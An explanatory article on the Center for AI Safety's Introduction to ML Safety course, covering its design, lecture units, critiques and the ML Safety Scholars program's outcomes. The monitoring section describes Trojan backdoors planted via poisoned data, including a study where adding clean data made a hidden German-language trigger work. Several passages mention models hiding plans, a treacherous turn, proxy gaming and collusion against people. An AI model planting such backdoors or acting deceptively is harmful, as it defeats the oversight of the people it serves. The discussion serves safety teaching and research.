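# Introduction to ML Safety: the Center for AI Safety's online course

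## Why the course was made and for whom

Introduction to ML Safety is a free online course on technical research into the safety of artificial intelligence, for people who already know machine learning. Dan Hendrycks, who did a PhD in machine learning at UC Berkeley, developed the course and gives the lectures. He directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the nonprofit behind it. Thomas Woodside, Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang announced its release on the Effective Altruism Forum on 6 August 2022, in *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety Course* (TW123, Dan H and Oliver Z, 2022). Hendrycks had worked on the material for eight months, and it still had gaps, including two missing lectures. The first students were still trying it out in a summer program, which ran from 20 June to 19 August according to *Introducing the ML Safety Scholars Program*.

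In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules. In machine learning, the programmer supplies examples and a score, and an optimization procedure adjusts the model's weights, a large set of numbers, until the outputs score well. Deep learning does this using neural networks with many layers. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) explains that this makes safety engineering difficult because nobody can read the rules off the weights, a short patch won't remove the errors, the parts don't separate into modules, and models develop abilities that nobody trained them for. For example, OpenAI's large language model GPT-3 became able to do arithmetic as the company scaled it up, without explicit training in it.

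Newcomers also need to know the term existential risk, or x-risk. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, define it as a risk that can permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest example. They note that views on x-risk from AI vary widely and that many people think it improbable, with some estimates in the single-digit percentages over the next century. Researchers can respond to such an estimate by dismissing the risk or by changing careers, and the course had to address both groups.

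### What was missing

In 2022, many people wanted to work on AI safety, but they were often just given a list of posts and papers. TW123 and colleagues thought this was a poor introduction, since newcomers are unlikely to make progress until they understand the existing work. They named three gaps. First, no course taught empirical safety research, which runs experiments on actual machine learning models. Second, no course was structured like a university course, with lectures, readings and assignments, so professors had nothing ready to adopt. Third, most of the existing material assumed readers were unusually open to the idea of existential risk from AI. They called this last gap perhaps the most important, because they wanted to bring in machine learning researchers, who might not be so open to it. They hoped the course would become the default for those researchers and for undergraduates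 starting out in the field.

University courses on the subject have since appeared. Harvard scheduled CS 2881: AI Safety for autumn 2025, and Harvard and MIT students had to submit a "Homework Zero" to apply, according to *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025).

In 2022 there was already a good introduction of another kind, Richard Ngo's course AGI Safety Fundamentals. It covered the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most tasks. Ngo had worked on the curriculum as a PhD student at Cambridge, originally to prepare newcomers for a local reading group where beginners felt out of place and experienced members kept explaining the same basic concepts. The course far outgrew that purpose, and TW123 and colleagues credited it with giving hundreds of people a better understanding of the field. They called it the best resource for anyone who wanted a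 conceptual overview.

Students in Introduction to ML Safety do different work from those in AGI Safety Fundamentals. They write code. In one assignment they implement methods from research on adversarial attacks, and in another they look for behaviour that an attacker has hidden in a model. According to a later notice for applicants, *Intro to ML Safety Virtual Program*, the two courses overlap so little that people could expect to get a lot out of this one whether or not they had taken AGI Safety Fundamentals. The separation was not strict, though. Under the LessWrong copy of *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course*, a reader whom the course team addressed as Richard suggested a paper on goal misgeneralization, in which a model stays competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal there, and the team added it to the readings.

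### Which topics got in

The course included only topics that many reasonable people worried about existential risk from AI consider valuable and that have an empirical machine learning component. TW123 and colleagues wrote that they exclude areas that "don't (yet)" have such a component, so a topic could qualify later.

The rule excludes an older style of safety research, in which researchers reason mathematically about future systems that nobody can yet test. Woodside and Hendrycks thought this work had made little progress, and that deep learning is hard to describe in the precise, universal terms its researchers want. The rule also excludes law, policy and governance. This reflects the intended audience more than a low opinion of such work, which Hendrycks and colleagues had already called integral to safe deployment. They had stuck to machine learning because they expected most of their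 readers to be technical.

Two borderline cases show how strictly the course team applied the rule. Power aversion, research on keeping AI systems from gaining more power than they need, was on the syllabus at launch but had no lecture because so little empirical work existed. The use of AI to do moral philosophy had no lecture either. *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* (2022), a post by Hendrycks and Woodside that goes through most of the areas the course covers, includes the topic but reports that researchers were doing nothing on it at the time.

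Another criterion in that post is that researchers can make progress on a problem without also making AI more capable in general. Hendrycks and Mazeika apply this criterion to a technique that others count as safety work, training language models on user preferences in tasks such as summarization or writing code. They reason that users prefer smarter models, so the training can amount to making models smarter. They would rather have researchers model longer-lasting values such as knowledge or friendship.

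This gives students a problem they can start on next week, with a dataset and a metric to improve. But if a decisive safety problem cannot yet be studied by experiment, students will hear about it only in the closing lectures, if at all, as a hazard rather than something to work on.

### Where the material came from

Most of the course's content came from earlier writing by Hendrycks and his collaborators. Its division into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety comes from the 2021 paper "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety", which Hendrycks wrote with Nicholas Carlini of Google, John Schulman of OpenAI and Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley. They argue for safety in terms engineers would accept, citing a study for the US Department of Defense which found that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety are made early in its development. They also give the example of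 the 737 MAX. Boeing took shortcuts on the plane to keep pace with competitors, and 346 people died in two crashes. The paper uses the phrase "permanent catastrophes" in an appendix that grades problems by importance.

In the *Open Problems* post, Hendrycks and Woodside explain that this restraint was deliberate, because the paper was for an academic audience, much of which would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. The post is part of Pragmatic AI Safety, a sequence they published in 2022 for readers who did want that discussion. In it they proposed to work on measurable problems in small steps, as the machine learning community does; to avoid making AI more capable along the way; and to consider the human factors around a system, such as incentives and safety culture.

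The same research problems already had two justifications by the time Hendrycks turned them into lectures. In the 2021 paper, for example, honesty in language models matters because it gives the people monitoring them a more accurate impression of what the models believe. In the 2022 post, it also matters because an honest model could not easily hide a plan to turn on its operators.

Hendrycks and Mazeika supplied the rest, namely the safety engineering terms "hazard", "exposure" and "vulnerability" and a list of ways AI might cause an existential catastrophe. The course uses this list in its final unit.

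### What the authors thought would move researchers

Woodside and Hendrycks based their picture of the people they wanted to reach mainly on Hendrycks's own experience, as they admitted, because nobody had surveyed experts on AI safety for some time. In their account, talk of AGI was not respectable among machine learning researchers, who remembered earlier inflated promises. "Safety" and "value alignment" were toxic words, and many researchers dismissed discussions of superintelligence as science fiction. Safety was gaining some standing through its association with uncertainty, adversarial robustness and reliability, which researchers already took seriously and which take up much of the course. Hendrycks went through the papers at NeurIPS 2021, one of the field's main conferences, and counted about 2% as related to safety. He and Woodside wanted that share to exceed 30% across all machine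 learning research.

They did not expect to achieve this by argument alone. They saw machine learning as a field driven by metrics, one that is very good at making progress once somebody has defined a goal empirically, made it tractable and given people a reason to pursue it. Theory had so far offered little that a deep learning researcher could act on. The first step for a new safety problem was therefore to find a good way to measure it, and a course full of benchmarks would look familiar to these researchers.

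The same view explains why the course recruits from inside deep learning. Woodside and Hendrycks observed that new methods periodically replace old ones, and that most leading figures of the earlier era did not stay at the top once deep learning took over. They argued that if skills transfer this poorly within machine learning, they should transfer even less well from more distant fields. Datasets, research communities and safety culture do survive such changes. If more people had cared about safety in 2009, they wrote, many more professors would probably have been working on it in 2022, with students of their own.

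One reader took this to mean that machine learning researchers can make significant progress on safety without really changing what they do, and found that worrying. The authors replied that they were describing how the field comes to know things, and that they strongly opposed advancing capabilities in the name of safety. That answers part of the worry, but a course that borrows a field's habits to win it over still has to get its students to choose different problems.

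### Two audiences in one course

The course has to suit both people who already worry about x-risk and people who only want the technical content. TW123 and colleagues leave most of the x-risk argument to the last unit, reasoning that a topics course typically ends with the broader importance of its subject. However, the opening lecture previews existential hazards, and some of the technical topics were chosen for their relevance to x-risk. The team is interested in Trojans, models that misbehave only when they see an attacker's trigger, mainly because the detection methods might also expose an AI that behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop behaving well. A student could still do the robustness assignments without forming a view about extinction risk.

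The fullest defence of this arrangement is in a LessWrong comment on the 2022 review *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*. The reviewer, an engineer in the oil and gas industry, had wanted concrete accounts of how AI could lead to catastrophe. The commenter agreed that more of them would motivate the material better, but said that technically minded students don't necessarily care how each research direction relates to existential risk (x-risk), and that a lot of emphasis on it might put them off. They might conclude that they had to accept the x-risk arguments before working on these problems, which the commenter thought untrue. Or they might recommend the course less, so fewer people would come across the x-risk material.

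For *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (December 2022), Vael Gates and Collin Burns randomly selected authors from three leading machine learning conferences and had 28 of them rate introductory materials on AI safety by how much they liked them, agreed with them and found them informative. The participants rated a series of blog posts by Steinhardt highest. They gave the lowest ratings to essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith, which people already concerned about existential risk tend to admire. In written answers, the researchers asked for empirical evidence and for materials written by AI researchers, and several disliked philosophical approaches or a focus on existential risk.

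This fits the design of the course well, but it may be weaker support than it seems. Commenters on the survey noted that Steinhardt's posts barely touch on x-risk, so a researcher could like them, agree with them and carry on as before. Gates and Burns did not ask anybody whether they had changed their mind.

Many people certainly publish on AI safety without x-risk in mind. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, in Tech Policy Press, summarizes a review of peer-reviewed papers up to November 2023, in which only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction risk. For some of the course's topics, people can probably do useful work whether or not x-risk is their motive. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, use ordinary security to argue that researchers should look beyond attacks that alter an image by tiny amounts: malware that slips past a detector has succeeded, whatever it looks like.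 Power aversion is harder to motivate without x-risk. Hendrycks and Woodside list the criticism that it could make models less economically valuable, and a student with no interest in x-risk has little reason to pick it.

The reviewer on LessWrong drew a different conclusion from the same design, arguing that it would be better to remove the x-risk chapter if it was mostly going to show quotes by famous people without properly engaging with the arguments. This seems right as a point about persuasion, since a sceptic who sits through the whole course and finds only appeals to authority at the end has a reason to stay sceptical. However, the chapter was unfinished. Woodside, who gave feedback on the review, expected the chapter to be complete by the end of the autumn, and according to one comment, Hendrycks planned to add more of the arguments soon.

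## What the course teaches

After an introduction and an optional review of deep learning, the course turns to safety engineering, and the first thing students learn there is an equation:

risk = vulnerability × exposure × hazard

"Hazard" here covers both how common a source of danger is and how much harm it can do. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the equation notional, and the multiplication signs only mean that the factors interact.

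One of the course's examples is a slippery floor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a corridor is wet on 20 days out of 100 (hazard), 50 people cross it on each wet day (exposure), and one crossing in 1,000 causes an injury (vulnerability). The risk is then 20 × 50 × 0.001, or one injury per 100 days. Fixing half of the leaks lowers this to 0.5. A sign that sends 40 of the 50 people another way lowers it to 0.2, and shoes with better grip, which cut injuries to one crossing in 4,000, lower it to 0.25. None of these measures is very good alone, but together they lower the risk to 10 × 10 × 0.00025 = 0.025, or one injury in 4,000 days.

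Hendrycks and Mazeika also divide the risk by the ability to cope, meaning how well people can recover. If people lose control of a powerful AI system, that ability may be zero, which would make the risk limitless.

Each research area in the course addresses one or more factors in the equation. Robustness reduces vulnerability, monitoring reduces exposure, and alignment reduces hazards from the model itself. Systemic safety addresses all three factors in the model's surroundings.

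*My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, a review by an oil and gas engineer, describes this mapping as hard to follow because exposure means contact with a hazard, whereas monitoring "exposes" hazards in the sense of bringing them to light. Commenting on a related point, Woodside noted that an anomaly detector could recognize a situation in which an AI system would be dangerous and stop people from using it there. That would reduce exposure, so the mapping works for a detector connected to an off-switch, but less well for a tool that only informs somebody.

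The reviewer would have preferred to calculate risk by multiplying the probability of an event by its severity. Hendrycks's later textbook includes both versions. Its section *Risk Decomposition* starts with probability and severity, then breaks risk down further into hazard, exposure and vulnerability.

The areas also overlap. The reviewer asked why a model isn't already aligned if its goals carry over reliably from training to deployment. One answer the reviewer considered is that the goals may have been wrong to begin with, and a robust model would then pursue them reliably. Woodside didn't comment on this, but did answer a complaint that systemic safety is not a barrier in its own right, saying that stopping attackers from stealing secrets or taking over models is one. A reader of the review thought honesty could just as well go under monitoring, where Hendrycks and colleagues had put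 it in 2021 before the course moved it to alignment.

### How accidents happen

The second safety engineering lecture compares several models of accidents. In the Swiss cheese model, each safeguard is a slice with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up, so several imperfect safeguards can still protect people well. The bow tie model puts the accident in the middle, measures that prevent it on the left, and measures that limit the damage on the right.

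Both models describe an accident as a chain of events. STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, instead treats safety as a matter of control. Regulators, managers, operators and machines constrain each other through instructions and feedback, and accidents happen when those controls are inadequate. Investigators using STAMP therefore look for weaknesses throughout the organization rather than a single root cause. Hendrycks and Mazeika prefer this view because causes such as competitive pressure or a poor safety culture are hard to represent as links in a chain.

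The reviewer liked the accident models, which engineers commonly use, but thought the course had put monitoring on the wrong side of the bow tie. An alarm that goes off when the floor is wet makes a fall less likely but not less painful. This correction seems right, and Woodside's example of taking a system out of use fits it, since that also happens before the accident.

STAMP was a bigger disappointment, because the course explains it but never applies it. The reviewer wasn't sure it could be applied, since machine learning had not yet had a disaster on the scale of the loss of the space shuttle Columbia to investigate. Woodside did not answer this objection. Students in the summer of 2022 did get some practice, though not with an AI system. According to the program's curriculum, *Preparing for ML Safety Scholars*, they took notes on a talk by Leveson and then discussed an everyday problem,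 such as malaria or their own procrastination, first as a chain of events and then in terms of systemic factors.

The third lecture is about black swans, extreme events that nobody has seen before. They matter most where the distribution of outcomes has a long tail, so that one event can outweigh all the others combined and past averages are a poor guide to the future. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems overreacted to odd market movements, set off a feedback loop and wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value in minutes. Students then answer written questions on the whole unit.

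### Robustness

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered to make a model fail, such as a photo with changes too small to notice. In adversarial training, the model learns from the worst version of each example that an attacker could produce:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\right]$$

Here x is an input, y its correct label, θ the model's weights, and L the loss, a number that grows as the answers get worse. The attacker adds δ, which can change each part of the input by at most ε. The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is the training.

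A model with two inputs and two weights can illustrate one round, again with invented numbers. It multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results to get a score, and answers "cat" if the score is positive. The weights are (2, −1) and the inputs for a picture of a cat are (0.5, 0.4), so the score is 0.6 and the model correctly answers "cat". The loss in this example is how far the score falls below 1, which is 0.4 here.

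The attacker can change each input by up to 0.25. The most damaging change lowers the first input and raises the second, giving (0.25, 0.65). The score falls to −0.15, the model misclassifies the cat, and the loss rises to 1.15.

The training step then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered picture. With this loss and a step size of 1, gradient descent adds the altered inputs to the weights, which become (2.25, −0.35). The altered picture now scores 0.335. This alteration is still the worst the attacker can make within the limit, so the model now recognizes the cat under any allowed alteration.

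In a deep network, finding the worst alteration is much harder. The lecture covers projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that alters the input in many small steps that increase the loss, moving it back within the limit whenever a step goes over. PGD may miss the worst alteration, so a model that survives it can still fail against a better attack. The lecture also covers robustness certificates, mathematical guarantees about a model's behaviour in new situations. TW123 and colleagues thought this work might one day guarantee that a model will not turn on its operators in certain situations.

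The second robustness lecture covers unusual events that are not deliberate attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that encounters a stop sign on a shirt, on an open gate or upside down in a traffic officer's hand. Researchers can test models against such cases with simulated data and stress tests. Students complete a coding assignment on adversarial robustness and answer written questions on the unit.

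The reviewer saw little difference between the two lectures, since both seemed to be mainly about adversarial training and neither dealt with especially severe events. Most examples came from image classifiers, and the reviewer doubted that rotating pictures would help anyone align a far more powerful system. Woodside agreed, but said such techniques can give insight into what general robustness will require. This modest defence will not greatly reassure a student hoping for methods that carry over directly to advanced AI.

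### Monitoring

Monitoring is the longest unit, with five lectures. The first is on anomaly detection, which means recognizing inputs unlike those a model has learned from. The simplest method uses the model's own confidence. A classifier gives each class k a raw score $z_k$, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The detector takes the largest probability and treats a low value as a sign of an anomaly. If the scores for cat, dog and horse are 3, 1 and 0, the exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, and the largest probability is 20.1/23.8, or 0.84. Suppose the classifier sees that picture and four others, with these invented results:

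| Input | Type | Largest probability |
|---|---|---|
| Clear dog | normal | 0.95 |
| Cat | normal | 0.84 |
| Blurred horse | normal | 0.60 |
| Random noise | anomaly | 0.70 |
| Lorry | anomaly | 0.40 |

Students measure detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen anomaly as more anomalous than a randomly chosen normal input. Three normal inputs (the dog, the cat and the blurred horse) and two anomalies (the lorry and the noise) make six pairs. The lorry has a lower probability than all three normal inputs, so the detector ranks those three pairs correctly. The noise has a lower probability than the dog and the cat but a higher one than the blurred horse, which adds two more correct pairs. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give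 1.

Someone also has to choose a threshold. Flagging everything below 0.75 catches both anomalies but raises a false alarm over the horse, while flagging everything below 0.5 misses the noise. False alarms matter because operators who get too many stop responding. Missing the noise is also a realistic failure. Hendrycks and colleagues reported in 2021 that detectors for large-scale images still couldn't reliably recognize random noise as anomalous.

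The reviewer worried that these methods work only when researchers already know what counts as normal. Some of the methods train a detector on one dataset of normal examples and another of anomalies. Woodside replied that such a detector can also catch anomalies unlike the ones it was trained on.

The lecture on interpretable uncertainty is about calibration. If a calibrated model gives a 70% chance of rain on many days, it rains on 70% of them, so people know when to trust the model and when to override it. The reviewer wondered whether this is safety work, since better forecasts make a model more powerful. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared calibration with accuracy across many models and found that the answer depends on the measure. Improvements in the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes, correlated strongly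 with accuracy (95.5% for language models and 98.5% for vision models). For root mean square calibration error, which compares a model's confidence with how often it is right, the correlations were only 20.1% and 15.2%. The lecture covers both measures.

Transparency researchers try to show how a model reaches its answers, for example with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the result. The lecture includes a warning that many of these maps are fun to look at but reveal little about the model. In the summer program, students read papers on the subject, including Zachary Lipton's "The Mythos of Model Interpretability". According to *Preparing for ML Safety Scholars*, they had to summarize each paper and describe a strength or weakness that it didn't mention.

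A Trojan usually gets into a model through poisoned training data. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a face recognition system that controls entry to a building and lets in anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. The reviewer didn't see how this related to an AI that deceives its operators on its own. Woodside replied that poisoning makes a model do a specific thing in a specific situation, which may resemble a treacherous turn, a sudden change in the model's behaviour. The team hopes Trojan detection will also expose such turns.

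This lecture is several years old, and researchers have since found that adding ordinary data can make poisoning work. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a copy of the model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

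One suggested explanation is that the poisoned lists alone leave it unclear whether the odd behaviour goes with the task or with the name, and training favours the task. The clean lists show that the task alone isn't responsible. Someone who checks a batch of training data by itself could therefore find it harmless and still end up with a backdoor. This problem affects the course's Trojan assignment less, because students examine a finished model. However, a later eight-week version asked students to choose two of four coding assignments, and Trojan detection was no longer one of them.

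The last monitoring lecture covers behaviour that nobody programmed in, including proxy gaming, where a model finds a way to score well without doing what people wanted. The reviewer asked whether a detector for this just measures how badly somebody specified the goal. Woodside gave the example of a team that could ask a large group of people what they think, but uses a cheaper reward model instead. A detector that could flag when the reward model was drifting away from people's views, without anyone having to ask them again, would be very useful.

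### Alignment, later "Control"

The alignment unit starts with the difference between honesty and truthfulness. A model is truthful if its statements match the world and honest if they match what it represents internally, so a model with false beliefs can be honest without being truthful. The reviewer thought the lecture belonged with interpretability and couldn't work out how the language model in one example had come to "lie". Woodside could only say that the paper behind the example was still under review.

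The machine ethics lecture introduces the main ethical theories, then covers tests of whether models can apply them. It also covers the moral parliament, an automated process in which different theories would influence a decision. For the coding assignment, students use transparency tools to look for inconsistencies in language models trained to make ethical judgements. The reviewer saw little in the tests beyond complicated pattern recognition, and results from Ren and colleagues give this view some support. Scores on ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge that Hendrycks helped create, correlated 82.2% with general ability. On MACHIAVELLI, which measures how models behave in text-based games, more capable models tended to do worse.

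This unit changed more than the others. TW123 and colleagues had promised the missing lecture on power aversion for autumn 2022, but the early 2023 schedule still had only slides and a new date. The eight-week version left the topic out of its lecture list and renamed the unit "Control". The course website's README also uses the new name, and still describes the unit as being about reducing the hazards inherent in a machine learning system.

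### Systemic safety

This unit covers ways to use machine learning to make the world around AI safer. The first lecture is mainly about forecasting, which might help institutions make better decisions when AI is changing things quickly. The reviewer found the lecture too similar to the one on calibration and wanted to hear more about how forecasts would make AI safer. Students in the summer program discussed how such tools could lead to worse decisions.

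The cyberdefense lecture covers detecting intruders and malicious programs, patching software automatically, and fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether any crash it. When the reviewer asked what this had to do with aligning AI, Woodside pointed out that someone could steal a responsible developer's models and use them irresponsibly.

AI systems can now do much more for software defense than this list suggests. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. Unlike a fuzzer, which can try only some of the possible inputs, a proof covers all of them within stated limits. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test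 Entry Points* (2026), these proofs apply to specified entry points, inputs under 64 MB, and a model of the computing environment, so they don't show that the libraries are secure in every use. Still, a student who takes up cyberdefense because of the lecture should start from newer material.

Cooperative AI uses game theory to study how several AI systems could avoid destructive conflict. One standard example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but a hunter who doesn't trust the other can settle for a hare alone. The reviewer saw the relevance to disasters involving many AI systems, but doubted that AI would solve such problems any better than economists do. The lecture also covers the risk that AI systems that work well together might collude against people.

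### Existential risk and the safety-capabilities balance

The final unit gives general arguments that AI poses an existential risk, then describes specific ways this could happen. These include weaponization, highly persuasive AI, and value lock-in, where technology entrenches the values of one powerful group. TW123 and colleagues chose to include too many possibilities rather than too few.

By early 2023 the unit also had a lecture called "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans", which replaced a planned lecture on the coevolution of humans and AI. It uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, which can apply to anything that varies, passes on its traits and spreads at a rate that depends on those traits. AI systems that compete with each other might meet these conditions. At the end of the course, students write a reflection evaluating the arguments about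 AI safety for themselves.

The lecture on the safety-capabilities balance explains how to meet Hendrycks's criterion that safety research shouldn't also make AI more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers measure how much a method improves both a safety metric and a measure of general ability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. A new anomaly detector improves the balance if it has a better AUROC and the classifier's accuracy stays the same, but not if the AUROC went up only because the whole model got better. Some researchers argue that they need more capable models to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that researchers can work on plenty of neglected problems now, and that other people will advance capabilities anyway.

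The reviewer thought the course might fail its own test, since making an image classifier more robust looks a lot like making it better. Woodside replied that robustness and general capabilities are negatively correlated, because robust models tend to be less accurate, but conceded that anomaly detection is somewhat more correlated with capabilities.

Ren and colleagues later measured this for robustness. For language models, they combined scores on ordinary benchmarks into a single measure of ability and calculated each safety benchmark's correlation with it. For vision models, they used ImageNet accuracy instead. Among 63 adversarially trained vision models, resistance to PGD had a correlation of −41.8% with accuracy, which supports Woodside. But performance on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photos that models often misclassify, had a correlation of 97.9%, which supports the reviewer. Language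 models showed a similar split. Resistance to jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, was negatively correlated with ability, while performance on an older test of deliberately difficult questions had a correlation of 81.5%.

Hendrycks co-wrote *Safetywashing*, so it was not an outside check, although its results were unfavorable to ImageNet-A, which he helped create. The correlations also compare different models, so they don't show what happens when someone makes a particular model more robust. To find that out, a student would have to take both measurements the lecture recommends.

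## How the course was taught, from ML Safety Scholars to later runs

CAIS first taught the course in ML Safety Scholars (MLSS), a paid online program for undergraduates. Hendrycks had machine learning researchers in mind for the course, but most of these first students weren't researchers. Applicants needed differential calculus, some programming, and either linear algebra or introductory statistics. They didn't need any machine learning, so the organizers taught it for five weeks before starting the safety material.

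CAIS put the program together quickly. It opened applications on 4 May 2022, closed them on 31 May and started teaching on 20 June. Woodside, the project manager, explained in a comment under *Introducing the ML Safety Scholars Program* that the team had seen the need for it only a few weeks earlier. According to Woodside's retrospective, CAIS admitted just over 100 of more than 450 applicants. The FTX Future Fund, a cryptocurrency exchange's philanthropic fund, provided the money through a program that let outside people choose some of its grants.

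Anyone could already watch the machine learning lectures for free, and CAIS was about to release the safety lectures too, so the program had to offer more than a motivated student could get at home. It provided deadlines, teaching assistants, other students and a stipend of $4,500, or $500 a week for nine weeks. Woodside set the stipend at roughly the level of undergraduate research grants, and didn't want it to tempt students who could already do research into taking a course instead.

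### What students did each week

The first two weeks used an introductory MIT course, or a PhD-level one from Carnegie Mellon for students who already knew the basics. Weeks three to five used a deep learning course from the University of Michigan, with some lectures on language models from New York University. Introduction to ML Safety filled weeks six to eight. Week seven covered all eight topics in monitoring and alignment, which the later eight-week version spread over three weeks. The program ended with an optional project. Students who skipped it received $500 less, and those who did it needed an extra week, so the program took ten weeks instead of nine.

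In a typical week, students watched lectures, wrote code, did a set of readings and attended a one-hour discussion. From week three they also summarized research papers, which Hendrycks suggested partway through the program. According to *Preparing for ML Safety Scholars*, the first two papers were on Adam, a widely used optimization method, and dropout, a way to stop networks from memorizing their training data. Students had to write at least 150 words on each. They liked writing the summaries more than almost anything else in the program, and one told Woodside that it felt like "roleplaying as a researcher".

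The other readings were about the future of AI in general. In week one, students watched a documentary for a general audience in which the experts contradict each other, then had to pick one claim and investigate it. CAIS raised everybody's stipend by $4 to pay for the film. In week four, they read Holden Karnofsky's essays arguing that this could be the most important century in history, and in week five, Joseph Carlsmith's long report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk.

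This reversed the order of the course, which leaves most of the x-risk argument to the final unit. MLSS students had read Carlsmith before the first safety lecture. Woodside thought these readings were quite important because the online courses focus on machine learning and don't provide the same foundation. Woodside may well be right about undergraduates who have applied to a safety program, but starting with these readings would be riskier with the researchers in Gates and Burns's survey, who gave Carlsmith's writing some of their lowest ratings.

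Students could get help at any of 16 weekly office hours, spread across time zones, and most of them did. Speakers including Karnofsky, Carlsmith and the machine learning researcher David Krueger usually drew 15 to 20 people. The discussion sections went badly. CAIS had too few teaching assistants to lead small groups, so the assistants put students into breakout rooms and moved between them, and some students ended up in rooms where nobody else would turn on a camera. Woodside concluded that discussions shouldn't be held without a designated facilitator.

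### Who finished and who left

Of the students who started, 63 graduated and 41 (about 40%) dropped out. Woodside published the reasons they dropped out, along with the share of all women and all men in the program who left for each reason. Students could have more than one reason.

| Reason for leaving | Students | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal, family or health reasons | 13 | 20% | 9% |
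| Wanted to spend time on other things | 12 | 13% | 8% |
| Harder or slower than expected | 8 | 13% | 11% |
| Plagiarism | 8 | 17% | 5% |
| Never submitted the first assignment | 4 | 3% | 4% |
| Work or school | 3 | 3% | 3% |
| Confusion over what staff expected | 2 | 3% | 1% |
| Unspecified | 6 | 7% | 5% |

Women were much more likely than men to drop out. Their odds of dropping out, the number who left divided by the number who stayed, were 5.5 times as high. Woodside gives an 80% confidence interval of 2.6 to 12. The more usual 95% interval would be about 1.7 to 18, which is very wide but still above 1, the value for no difference. Staff judged students' gender themselves because only graduates had reported it. Woodside regretted not following up more actively with students who were falling behind, especially women, and not making it clear that they could get extensions.

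Many students had also misjudged the workload, assuming that the 30 to 40 hours a week they had to agree to on the application form was an exaggeration. Woodside wanted to warn future applicants that it was not. Among graduates, though, 47% reported spending more than 30 hours a week and 78% more than 20, so over half spent no more than the low end of the estimate.

The deadlines made things worse. Work for week five, for example, was due on the first day of week seven, so students who left it until the last moment didn't start it until week six, when they were supposed to be learning new material. The team extended deadlines for everyone several times, canceled one assignment and made another optional. It also let students skip two assignments. Otherwise, about six more students would probably have failed to graduate in time.

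Most of this delay came from deep learning, which left less time for the safety unit. Woodside estimates that students spent about two weeks on that unit instead of three. The group meant to try out the new course therefore hurried through it. Woodside would have cut the introductory machine learning, which students found less useful, and given the time to deep learning and safety.

Woodside and the teaching assistants suspected 19 students of plagiarism, nearly one in five. At least two seemed to have enrolled for the money, planning to copy everything, and CAIS expelled them. Most of the others were probably less calculating. Students who struggled with the assignments plagiarized more, and one of them didn't seem to know the rules for code. CAIS had no detailed written policy at the start. It was also reluctant to grant extensions except for reasons such as illness, so a student who had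 tried hard and was still stuck on Sunday night could ask for one anyway, drop out or cheat. Woodside recommended giving everyone a few late days to use without explanation.

Woodside acknowledged that the stipend probably encouraged some of the cheating, but thought it well worth paying. Most graduates said they couldn't or wouldn't have taken part without it, and only five said it was their main motive.

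### What the graduates thought

All 63 graduates filled in an anonymous survey, because CAIS would pay the last of their stipend only after they confirmed in a separate form that they had done so. The 41 dropouts did not get this survey, but Woodside asked them for feedback, and many wanted a lower workload.

In the survey, 44 graduates said MLSS had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and one said it had made them think it was less important. This is a large shift, but the graduates were not sceptics to begin with. Ninety percent had already had some contact with AI safety or with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long taken AI risk seriously. Two thirds had read a book on AI safety, and 29% had completed AGI Safety Fundamentals or a similar reading group. They had also just spent ten weeks studying mostly one side of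 the argument. Woodside thought afterwards that the program should have included more counterarguments, such as those of the researcher Katja Grace.

Half of the graduates were in the first or second year of an undergraduate degree that autumn, and these students were more likely than older ones to report that MLSS had made them feel suited to safety research. Only about a quarter of graduates had used machine learning in a job. Their answers are good evidence that undergraduates interested in AI safety enjoyed the program and finished it more committed, but they can't show how a working machine learning researcher without that interest would respond to the same lectures.

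### Shorter runs for people who knew deep learning

CAIS didn't repeat the program. When someone asked in May 2023 whether it would run that summer, Woodside said it would not and gave no reason. FTX, whose fund had paid for the program, had gone bankrupt the previous November. By then CAIS was teaching the safety unit as a standalone course, in eight-week facilitated runs that required a solid background in deep learning.

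| Run | Dates | Hours a week | Stipend |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLSS | 20 June–late August 2022 | 30–40 | $4,500 |
| Fall 2022 | 26 September–18 November 2022 | at least 5 | $1,000 |
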